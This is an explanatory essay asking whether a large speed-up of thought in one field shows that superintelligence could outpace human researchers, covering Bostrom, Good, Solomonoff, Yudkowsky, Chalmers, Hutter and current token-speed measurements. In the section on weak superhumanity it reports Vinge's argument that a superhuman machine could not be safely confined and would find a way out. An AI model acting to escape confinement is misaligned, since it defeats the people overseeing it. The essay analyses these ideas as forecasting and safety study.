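# Does a Speed-Up of Thought in One Field Show How Superintelligence Could Outpace Human Researchers?

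## What does it mean for a machine to think faster than a researcher?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that would far outperform people at almost every kind of intellectual work. The best-known treatment of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the simplest case in it is a mind like a human's but faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of one person's brain, run on hardware that would let it think ten thousand times faster than the original. In the passage, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, the emulation would need only seconds to get through a book and one afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times human speed, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

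The arithmetic roughly holds. At ten thousand times human speed, ten hours of reading takes 3.6 seconds, and a five-hour afternoon becomes 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without sleep. The same factor makes the physical world look slow. A teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, or an hour and a quarter for the emulation (Bostrom says several hours). The emulation would have to wait for the cup to land, though it could read a couple of scientific papers in the meantime.

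Speed of thought has to be measured against a clock. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, treats a thinker as an agent that observes and acts on an environment, and compares the speeds of the two. If both speed up by the same factor, the agent notices nothing, and only an observer with a separate clock could tell. If only the agent speeds up, it receives less information per hour of its own time and has longer to think about each piece. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve its decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what any thinker can do with a fixed amount of information. A machine that thinks faster than a researcher is in this second situation, because it completes more steps of thought per calendar day while new evidence arrives at the old rate.

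### Three ways to be superintelligent

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. The standard example is a sped-up emulation of a human brain. A speed superintelligence has the greatest advantage on tasks with many steps that must be done in order, such as a proof in which each lemma depends on the one before.

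A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. It suits work that people can cut into parts, pursue side by side and check separately. Building a space shuttle is Bostrom's example, since different engineers can work on different components. Numbers alone are not enough, though. *Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, uses a minimal condition for collective intelligence:

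g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces alone on task x, and g is what the group produces when its members interact in pattern I. The group has to produce a better result than its best member would alone. A thousand agents that never read one another's output are still separate agents, however capable each one is.

A quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, thinks no more slowly than a person and is "vastly qualitatively smarter". It would surpass us in intelligence at least as far as we surpass chimpanzees. This form would matter most for problems whose parts are too interdependent to solve one at a time. Humans might be unable to solve some of those problems in practice, however much time and staff they had.

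A machine can have one form of superintelligence without another. *Building Safer AGI* points out that a machine on restricted hardware might think no faster than a person and still be qualitatively superintelligent. Actual systems tend to combine the forms. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) credits current AI agents with the beginnings of "speed, scale, and smarts", and cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a country would have many minds as well as gifted ones, so an observer could not tell from its achievements how much was due to speed.

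*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his point that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others indirectly. A fast mind with no better ideas than ours might design a cleverer mind after enough centuries of its own time. This possibility is a large part of why people expect speed alone to matter so much.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

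The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished fast minds from better ones two decades before Bostrom's book. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. If captors who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your house, you would surely find a way out, given some years of your own time. Vinge called a mind with human ability but much greater speed "weak superhumanity", and Bostrom later called it speed superintelligence. Vinge also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though at a millionfold speed-up three weeks is more than 57,000 years.

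Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster clock, though he conceded that it was hard to say what. He asked whether a dog with a hugely accelerated mind would ever produce a human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living," and plainly expected the answer no. He concluded that forecasts should start from strong superhumanity, even though much of the speculation of the time relied on the weak kind.

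Speed multiplies only the abilities a mind already has. Suppose a mind has one chance in a thousand of solving some problem in a year of thought, and each year is an independent try. Over a thousand years, its chance of success rises to about 63%. But if its chance in any one year is zero, it is still zero after a thousand years. The dog is in this second situation with general relativity. It is usually much harder to tell which situation a given human or machine is in with a given problem.

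Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues against runaway machine intelligence by pointing out that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh also argues that human intelligence depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. The second point is weaker, because a fast mind has plenty of subjective years and lacks only the experience that has to come from the slow outside world.

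A reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), observes that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. But the extra time would help with questions the candidate could eventually have answered anyway, and the dispute is about questions they could not. In the 1990s, the programmer Hal Finney proposed a better test, which Bostrom (1997) quotes in *Re: Genius dogs*. It would give an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society. Finney thought an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they tried.

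Bostrom had started that mailing-list exchange with a deliberately silly counterexample. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) imagined teaching twenty poodles the elementary operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation in simple steps on a tape. Engineers would upload the poodles to an enormous computer and have them execute an intelligent program, using a majority vote to correct mistakes by bored dogs. In *Re: Genius dogs*, Sandberg (1997) answered that the intelligence would belong to a higher level of the system, not to the dogs. He argued that speeding up a mind raises only its "quantitative intelligence", the number of problems it solves in a given period, so an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". Bostrom agreed, and added that the scheme would be useless in practice.

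Still, the poodle example raises a difficulty, because anything that can follow instructions can in principle run a cleverer mind's program, given enough time and scratch paper. Hutter makes a similar point from computer science, arguing that a clean boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw because many AI algorithms return better answers when they have more computation. The boundary is practical and depends on whether a mind can reach the answer with the time and memory it has.

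The dog example is also a weaker objection when the machine can already do competent research. To outpace people on questions they would eventually have answered themselves, such a machine would need only weak superhumanity in the field where those questions arise.

### Fast in one field

A narrow domain is a single field of work, such as the board game Go, pure mathematics or AI research. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one domain or a few, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. The calculator is the extreme case, because it has been better than everyone at arithmetic for half a century without getting any closer to doing other intellectual work, such as writing a thesis.

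AI research differs from arithmetic in two important ways. Although its job description may be narrow, it requires a wide range of skills, including programming, mathematics and experimental design. It also produces better AI.

### Speed, output and progress

Writers on this subject often use "faster" for four different quantities. Serial speed is how fast one line of thought advances when each step must wait for the one before. Throughput is the total thinking a system does per unit of time, across all its copies. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of researchers. The pace of progress is how much results or capabilities improve per calendar year.

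*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference between serial speed and throughput with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. This difference has larger consequences in research. Suppose a question takes a human researcher 50 days of thinking and then 50 days of waiting for an experiment, and machines of equal skill take over the thinking.

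| Who does the thinking | Serial speed | Throughput | Labour uplift | Days to an answer | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human researcher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| One machine at 10 times human speed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Ten machines at human speed, thinking does not divide | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten machines at human speed, thinking divides perfectly | 1 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 1.8 |

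All three machine arrangements have the same throughput. Where each thought depends on the last, nine of the ten ordinary-speed machines contribute nothing, so a tenfold throughput produces no uplift at all. And a tenfold uplift does not bring a tenfold pace, because the experiment still takes 50 days. An infinitely fast thinker would only double the pace. The experiment here is a bottleneck, a part of the research process that does not speed up and so limits the whole. (The example follows one question from start to finish. A laboratory with many questions, and enough equipment to test them all at once, would get more out of the ten ordinary machines.)

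*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers estimate AI has made them roughly four times as productive, and adds that there are reasons to think this is an overstatement. Even if the figure were exact, it would describe the researchers' productivity, which doesn't show that the models thought four times faster than the staff or that Anthropic's technology was improving at four times its former rate.

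### The intelligence explosion

An argument by the British statistician I. J. Good makes this question urgent. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1964, published in 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

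Good's premise is very strong because it assumes a machine that surpasses humans in every intellectual activity, whereas a fast theorem prover or a fast programmer surpasses them in only one. Good expected computers with pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but he still thought speed alone would probably not be enough. He considered it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", because the brain does so much at once.

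In current usage, an intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. One proposed route is a speed explosion, in which AI designs faster processors and then runs on them, so it can design the next ones sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better and cheaper AI, which speeds up the research again. It adds that even if research were fully automated, the time, energy and money needed to train models, run experiments and build hardware would slow the loop.

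If a machine does in days what took the specialists in one field years, we know that progress in that field was faster, but not why. The speed-up could come from high serial speed, thousands of copies, better ideas than the specialists had, or a field with few experiments to wait for. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By that standard, a calculator's speed at arithmetic is almost worthless as evidence. How much more likely does a large speed-up in one field make it that superintelligence would outpace human researchers generally, and how much more likely does it make an intelligence explosion?

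## How does the argument get from faster thinking to an intelligence explosion?

The argument from speed starts with a machine about as good as a competent researcher in one field, whereas Good started with a machine that surpasses people at everything. The argument has four premises, the last of which has two versions.

1. A machine can match a good human researcher in some field.
2. The machine can run many times faster than the researcher.
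3. Progress in the field rises with the speed at which its researchers think.
4. Either other fields respond to speed in the same way (the spread version), or the field is AI research, so the results make the machine itself better (the feedback version).

The first three premises support only the conclusion that the machine would outpace people in its own field. If it thinks a hundred times faster than they do, and progress rises in proportion, it would do a century of their work in a year.

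The spread version extends the speed-up from one field to research in general. It doesn't produce an explosion, because the machine is still only a hundred times faster ten years later. In the feedback version, the speed-up grows, and if it grows enough, it produces an intelligence explosion. But runaway progress in AI research doesn't imply faster progress in medicine or physics unless the improved machines are also better at those fields. Someone could consistently accept one version and reject the other.

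Premise 3 also leaves open how much progress rises, and in some fields it hardly rises at all. Hutter gives the example of a world with nothing but tic-tac-toe. A perfect strategy is easy to learn, so a player who thinks a million times faster makes moves sooner, but the moves are no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of the game would take an infeasible amount of computation, so extra speed can keep improving play for a very long time.

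Surveys of AI researchers have asked about a combination of the two versions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback will make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, and the median has been in that range since 2016. Because the question assumed AI that already does nearly all research, respondents did not have to judge whether success in one field would lead there.

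### Solomonoff's growing community

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985), a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, put the feedback version into equations eleven years before the better-known doubling argument. He imagined a machine that could solve problems about as well as a human in the areas it was designed for, and recommended starting with mathematics and science, especially computer science. Its owners would then make thousands of copies, and the copies would help make computers cheaper.

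Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community at the start counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Solomonoff's model is

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The upper equation describes money turning into artificial scientists, which happens faster as computers get cheaper. The lower one describes computers getting cheaper, which happens faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size doubles the computing power per dollar every four years, and a community twice as large does it in two. Together the equations give

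dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth that depends on the square of c is faster than exponential, and c reaches infinity in a finite time. R = 1 means spending enough in a year to buy an artificial community as large as the human one, at the starting price. At that level of spending, c reaches infinity after 4.6 years by Solomonoff's figures. It takes 11.1 years with a tenth of the money and 21.5 years with a hundredth, so cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long. (Solving the equation again gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.)

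Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because when one appears in science, the equations have usually stopped being valid. The weakest part of the argument was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially, since past falls had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in eleven years was very likely. A scientific community of that size might produce relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space travel, lasers and computers in a single year.

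*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but these equations don't require any machine to think faster than a person. The variable c measures throughput, so ten thousand machines at human speed count the same as one machine ten thousand times faster. This assumes that research can always be divided perfectly among machines. Chalmers does mention in a footnote that Solomonoff also considered a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

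### Infinitely many doublings in four years

The version of the argument based on faster minds comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the web essay *Staring Into The Singularity* in *Sites*, a post to a mailing list about future technology. Chalmers quotes the essay's central assumption: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it, which takes a calendar year for a human but six months for a machine that thinks twice as fast.

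Suppose that machines reach human ability and take over the design of computers. They need two years to double their speed. The next doubling also takes two years of their time, but only one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total calendar time | Speed afterwards | Subjective years so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
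| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 | 6 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4 years less 1.4 days | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1 million | 40 |

The first n doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. This total stays below four for every n, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, gives a continuous form of the same argument. Let y be the subjective time that the researchers have spent, and suppose that computer speed grows as eʸ. If the researchers run on those computers, their subjective time passes at that speed:

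dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

This goes to infinity when the calendar time t reaches the constant C. With a doubling every two subjective years, the continuous version takes only about 2.9 years, because the designers benefit from each small improvement immediately instead of waiting for a full doubling.

### What has to run at machine speed

The series assumes that all of the work of designing and making a faster computer runs at the machine's speed. But two years of human work on a new chip includes building equipment, making test chips and waiting to see whether they work, as well as thinking. If six months of the work for every doubling stays at its old pace, and only the other eighteen months' work speeds up, the gaps between doublings shrink towards six months and no further. Ten doublings then take eight years, and the speed never becomes infinite.

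A much smaller fixed part would also remove the infinity but would make little practical difference. If only 1% of the original two years, about a week, cannot speed up, the tenth doubling arrives after roughly 4.2 years, almost on the original schedule. The machine is then a thousand times faster than at the start. The size of the slow part therefore matters far more than whether the speed-up becomes infinite.

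*Sustained Strong Recursion* states openly how much has to speed up. Its researchers are software copies of people, running on the chips that their own factories make. Everybody else runs on those chips too, including the factory engineers, the customers who buy the chips and the investors who pay for the factories. The scenario also includes robots with sensors and manipulators that improve at the same rate. Yudkowsky calls it "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offers it only as an illustration of strong feedback.

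In the same post, Yudkowsky tests whether feedback is strong with a thought experiment in which Intel's chip designers get computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody can copy the technology. He guessed that the next doubling would take perhaps seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computers were not the main thing holding the designers back. If the designers themselves ran on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times faster. At that speed, they would get through a decade-long technical impasse, which Yudkowsky also considers, in about eight weeks of our time.

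A commenter objected to the Intel example, arguing that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could buy more of the old machines and link them together, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. The example is a guess about a company's work, as the post acknowledges, but it does distinguish two situations that people often confuse: researchers using AI as a better tool while still thinking at their old speed, and a speed explosion, in which the researchers are themselves AIs.

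The history of computing cannot settle whether doublings depend on subjective time. Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, fits equally well with the hypothesis that progress depends on calendar time and the hypothesis that it depends on how long researchers have thought and experimented. Human researchers have always thought at about the same speed, so the two hypotheses predict the same past. Yudkowsky preferred the second, arguing that chips improve because of research, not because years pass. His argument is reasonable but incomplete, because better chips depend on experiments and factories as well as thinking.

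The economist Robin Hanson had objected in November 1996, the day before Yudkowsky announced the essay. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) wrote that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that a doubling every two subjective years needed a more detailed argument. Someone replied on the same list that the machines already had human intelligence by assumption, and that speed alone would be enough. This answers Hanson's point about smartness, since premise 1 assumes human ability. But the reply gives no reason to expect each doubling to keep taking two subjective years. If every doubling took twice as much thought as the last, each would take the faster machines two calendar years, and the runaway would become ordinary exponential growth.

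Yudkowsky eventually gave up the hardware argument. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recalls asking at seventeen what would happen when computers did the research, but he no longer expects Moore's law to play much of a role. He argues that a machine could improve its algorithms, or spread onto more of the existing hardware, sooner than it could get chips from new factories. The speed at which processors carry out sequential steps had also barely risen since 2004. A year earlier, Hutter had judged an intelligence explosion implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Hutter disagree about whether better software alone can keep the feedback going, and the doubling series is irrelevant to that question.

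### A speed explosion without an intelligence explosion

Chalmers separates speed from intelligence by definition. If a machine becomes faster and nothing else about it changes, its intelligence has not increased. An intelligence explosion, in Chalmers's sense, is runaway growth in how intelligent machines are, and it could happen without a speed explosion, or the other way round. (This is narrower than current usage, which would also count faster machines that were no cleverer, if they sped up AI progress enough.)

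Gains in speed and gains in intelligence work well together. Chalmers imagines that a machine can, in two subjective years, build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Without the gain in speed, ten generations would take twenty years and multiply intelligence by about 2.6. With it, the same ten generations would take just under four years. In this example, faster thinking only makes the more intelligent machines arrive sooner, since something other than speed has to produce the 10% gain in each generation.

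Speed has the same supporting role in Chalmers's main argument. The argument goes from human-level AI to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and then to AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers uses faster hardware only to support the claim that the last step would come soon. The step itself depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

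Chalmers groups the ways an explosion might fail to happen under three headings. One is structural obstacles, which are failures of the feedback itself. Human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, or people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point. If each generation of machines were still twice as fast as the last, there would be an almost unlimited speed explosion with hardly any intelligence explosion. Chalmers points out that such machines would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion, because they would be slightly cleverer than us and enormously faster.

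Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he expects small gains in ability to produce large breakthroughs. His example is Alan Turing, whose small advantage over an average person was enough to design a computer rather than nothing of importance. This is good evidence that a small advantage can matter a great deal once, but an intelligence explosion requires it to do so in every generation of AI, even after the easy discoveries have been made.

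Correlation obstacles bear directly on narrow domains. Suppose programming ability is what Chalmers calls a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it can build a system with more still. Programming ability might then explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems stayed the same. The feedback version of premise 4 would then be true of AI research, but people would still keep pace in chemistry.

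Chalmers has a partial answer. The exploding ability only has to make a machine better at building AI chemists, not better at chemistry itself, just as people who play chess badly have built programs that beat every grandmaster. This gives the feedback version its own way to reach the general conclusion, without assuming that all fields respond to speed in the same way. It does assume that a good enough AI researcher can build a good researcher in any other field, and Chalmers regards how strongly these abilities are correlated as an open question.

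Finally, manifestation obstacles could keep machines from building better successors even when they are able to. War or an energy shortage might prevent it, governments might forbid it, or the machines might conclude that creating successors was against their own interests. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. Most of these obstacles would also stop a speed explosion, since machines that are prevented from building new chips cannot use them to get faster. Physics limits both kinds of explosion too, although Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

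### The view from inside

Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence by asking what a speed explosion would be like for those taking part in it. A single agent notices nothing when its environment speeds up as much as it does, and the same would be true of a whole society of artificial minds in a simulated world. Its members would notice the change only if they could observe our world, where people would appear to slow down but not to become less intelligent. If the speed-up followed a curve like Yudkowsky's, the society's infinite future would fit into a finite stretch of our time, but its members would still experience progress at a normal pace.

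Hutter concludes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. But the claim about outpacing human researchers compares how much two groups achieve in the same calendar time, so it doesn't matter how progress looks from inside the faster group. A society that ran a thousand times faster than ours would complete a century of research about every five weeks, even if its members rightly saw their progress as ordinary.

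The claim holds only if everything speeds up equally, as it would in research whose whole subject matter is inside the computer, such as pure mathematics or the behaviour of a program. A biologist whose thinking was sped up, but who studied cells in a laboratory outside, would notice immediately, because the cells would still divide at their usual rate and the wait would seem very long. Hutter remarks that discovering new physics would be difficult or impossible in a virtual world, so a society could be a thousand years ahead of us in mathematics but hardly ahead in particle physics.

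Hutter also argues that outsiders would soon be unable to recognise what they were seeing, and in the extreme case would observe only noise. That would make it hard to judge how intelligent the society had become, but outsiders could still use its results without following the thinking behind them. A proof-checking program can confirm a theorem that no human understands. A clinical trial would take as long as it does now, but it could show that a drug works even if nobody outside knew how its inventors found it.

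## How much faster than people do AI systems think today?

Premise 2 is that a machine can run many times faster than a researcher of equal ability. People who find this obvious are usually thinking of the hardware. The fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while computer transistors can switch billions of times a second. Taken at face value, that is a ratio of at least ten million, larger than the most extreme of Bostrom's examples.

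### A 10,000-fold speed-up on paper

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more cautious comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a warning about superintelligence. They allow a thousand transistor operations for the work of each neural spike, and conclude that a machine could still do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person:

10⁹ operations per second ÷ (1,000 operations per spike × 100 spikes per second) = 10,000

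The thousand counts only operations that have to happen one after another. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, supposes that it takes hundreds of transistors to represent the state of a single neuron, and that those transistors have to change a thousand times in series for every spike. More transistors working in parallel would make the machine bigger but not slower. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many transistors that would take, but the supplement's authors would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in series.

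The figure is meant as a claim about what physics allows, not a prediction about any particular machine, so showing that no existing AI runs at that speed doesn't refute it. But premise 2 is about a machine that can also do a good researcher's work, and we can't work out from the speed of its transistors how many steps that work will take.

### How long a token takes

Today's leading AI systems are built around large language models, which produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words). To choose a token, a model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which needs the result of the one before. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

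The model can't finish choosing the 500th token until it has the 499th, so its serial speed is the number of tokens it writes per second in a single conversation. The same limit applies to reasoning, since current models work through hard problems by writing out long chains of intermediate steps. Reading is faster because the model can process all the words of a question together.

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil used this process to argue against comparing neurons with transistors. He starts with the A100, an AI chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Hardly anything useful happens in one tick. Reading from the chip's fastest cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level of memory takes 200 to 350. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more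 than 6,000 ticks. Multiplications that use the chip at close to full capacity take about 100 microseconds.

A typical large model has around a hundred layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen one after another. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second. At that rate, one token takes 28 million ticks of the processor's clock.

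The same model could write about 1,100 tokens a second instead of fifty if each multiplication took only the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, though this would leave most of the chip's capacity unused. Some systems now run at about that speed. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and a partner company passed 1,000 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model on a standard server with eight AI chips. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a jump from 596 to 848 tokens a second in about a month on the same rack. Those 848 tokens a second came from one session, so the figure measures serial speed rather than the rack's total throughput.

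The most capable models are slower. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens a second on its highest setting, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Customers can pay twice the price for a "fast mode" that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster, Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

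### Speed against breadth

Erdil also argues that machines lose speed as they become more general. Computers multiply whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. But Erdil estimated that in 2024 a language model wrote only about twenty times faster than a person, at 20 words a second compared with one. A smaller model with fewer layers would write faster but less well. Being faster at one task isn't enough to count as thinking faster, since a calculator does arithmetic faster than any language model but doesn't think faster.

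A machine can reach human ability at a task before it reaches human speed, so premise 1 doesn't guarantee premise 2. Erdil gave the example of chess in 1997, in reply to an objection that whenever AI has managed a task at all, it has been far faster than people. Programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players then, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think. Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, needed a supercomputer to play at that level within normal time limits.

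Erdil went further and concluded that there was "no meaningful sense in which machine learning models today think faster than humans". This rests on an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip. A language model needs at most 10¹² operations per token, so a brain would have enough capacity to run one at 1,000 tokens a second or more. But this compares how much arithmetic brains and chips can do in a second. People can't use that capacity to write a thousand words a second, and a researcher waiting for an answer cares how soon it arrives.

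In another reply, a commenter who worked on AI chips proposed a machine designed for speed above all, in which each connection in a network would have its own multiplier instead of sharing a few hundred thousand with all the others. The commenter estimated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than the brain, but that a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil doubted that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough, and pointed out that each layer would still have to wait for the one before. The commenter didn't expect anyone to build the machine soon, because slower chips that many users can share are worth more.

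The argument started again after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, asked in an online forum why one critic had called the 10,000-fold estimate "utterly false". The critic accepted that AI could run quite a bit faster than people, but didn't think transistor speeds were a reason to believe it. Harms answered that a more complicated neuron would need more computation in total, but not necessarily more steps in series.

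Another participant argued that if a machine could run the brain's algorithms at all, it could run them much faster. By a rough estimate, a processor uses 10,000 times as much power as a brain of the same volume, and chip designers usually turn extra power into speed. This convinced the critic, who withdrew the objection and called the book's argument "directionally correct". Others still thought that a spike might take far more than a thousand operations, perhaps even billions. That would undermine the speed estimate only if most of those operations had to happen in sequence.

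In terms of energy, a large speed-up looks physically possible and even practical. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that was equally efficient and 10,000 times faster would need 200 kilowatts. A machine built from chips that use 700 watts to do a brain's worth of arithmetic, as in Erdil's estimate, would need seven megawatts, which a large data centre could easily supply. But buying 10,000 chips doesn't make one thinker 10,000 times faster, and with current designs it is much easier to use them to run many copies at ordinary speed.

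### Ten bits a second

Comparing machine and human speed also requires a figure for people. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports the best-known estimate, by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, who collected measurements of human performance from nearly a century of research. They found that people think at about five to twenty bits a second, and typically about ten. Our senses take in about a billion bits a second.

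The figure of ten bits per second measures how quickly a person can settle on one outcome among many possible ones. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains this with typing, where the rate depends on how many characters the typist produces per second and how unpredictable they are. English is quite predictable, at very roughly one bit per character, so someone who types ten characters a second produces about ten bits a second. By the same estimate, a model that writes 100 tokens a second, at around four characters each, produces about 400 bits a second, or forty times the typist's rate.

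Other measurements of people give somewhat different rates. Speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits a second, according to research that *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews. But *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) puts conversational English at only about 13 bits a second, because a listener who has followed the conversation can guess much of what comes next. The 2026 paper also describes an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the ten-bit limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Their objection makes little difference here because research is mostly deliberate thought.

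The ten bits are also consistent with Erdil's 10¹⁵ operations. Like a language model, a brain apparently does an enormous amount of internal work for each small choice it produces.

### Three hundred times faster, in tokens

Researchers spend most of the day not typing, so typing speed is not a very good measure of how fast they think. Suppose instead that a person thinks at the equivalent of one token a second for eight hours a day, or 28,800 tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second around the clock produces 8.64 million, or 300 times as many. Speed accounts for a factor of 100, and running 24 hours a day instead of eight accounts for the other factor of three.

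The real speed-up would be 300 times if the model needed as many tokens as the person to solve a problem and solved it on the first attempt. Otherwise, we have to divide 300 by the number of tokens the model uses for each of the person's, and again by the number of attempts it makes one after another.

| Model tokens for each human token | Attempts in a row | Speed-up in solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
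| 1 | 1 | 300 |
| 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the person finishes first. The ratio could also be too low if the model already knows something the person would have to work out. It has no meaning for a problem the model can't solve.

A model that writes tokens faster can still take longer to finish a task if it uses more of them. Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its highest setting, at 54 tokens a second, about half the speed of Fable 5.2. But *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Astra averages 19.2 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, while Fable averages 44.1. Multiplying speed by time gives roughly 62,000 tokens per task for Astra and 270,000 for Fable.

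Fable gets the highest score of any model on those tests, so its extra tokens are not simply wasted. Breadth and quality still take time, as Erdil argued. The quickest system in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* is GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, at 0.6 minutes per task, more than seventy times faster than Fable. These figures are the number of tokens divided by the model's output speed, so they leave out time an agent spends waiting for a program to run.

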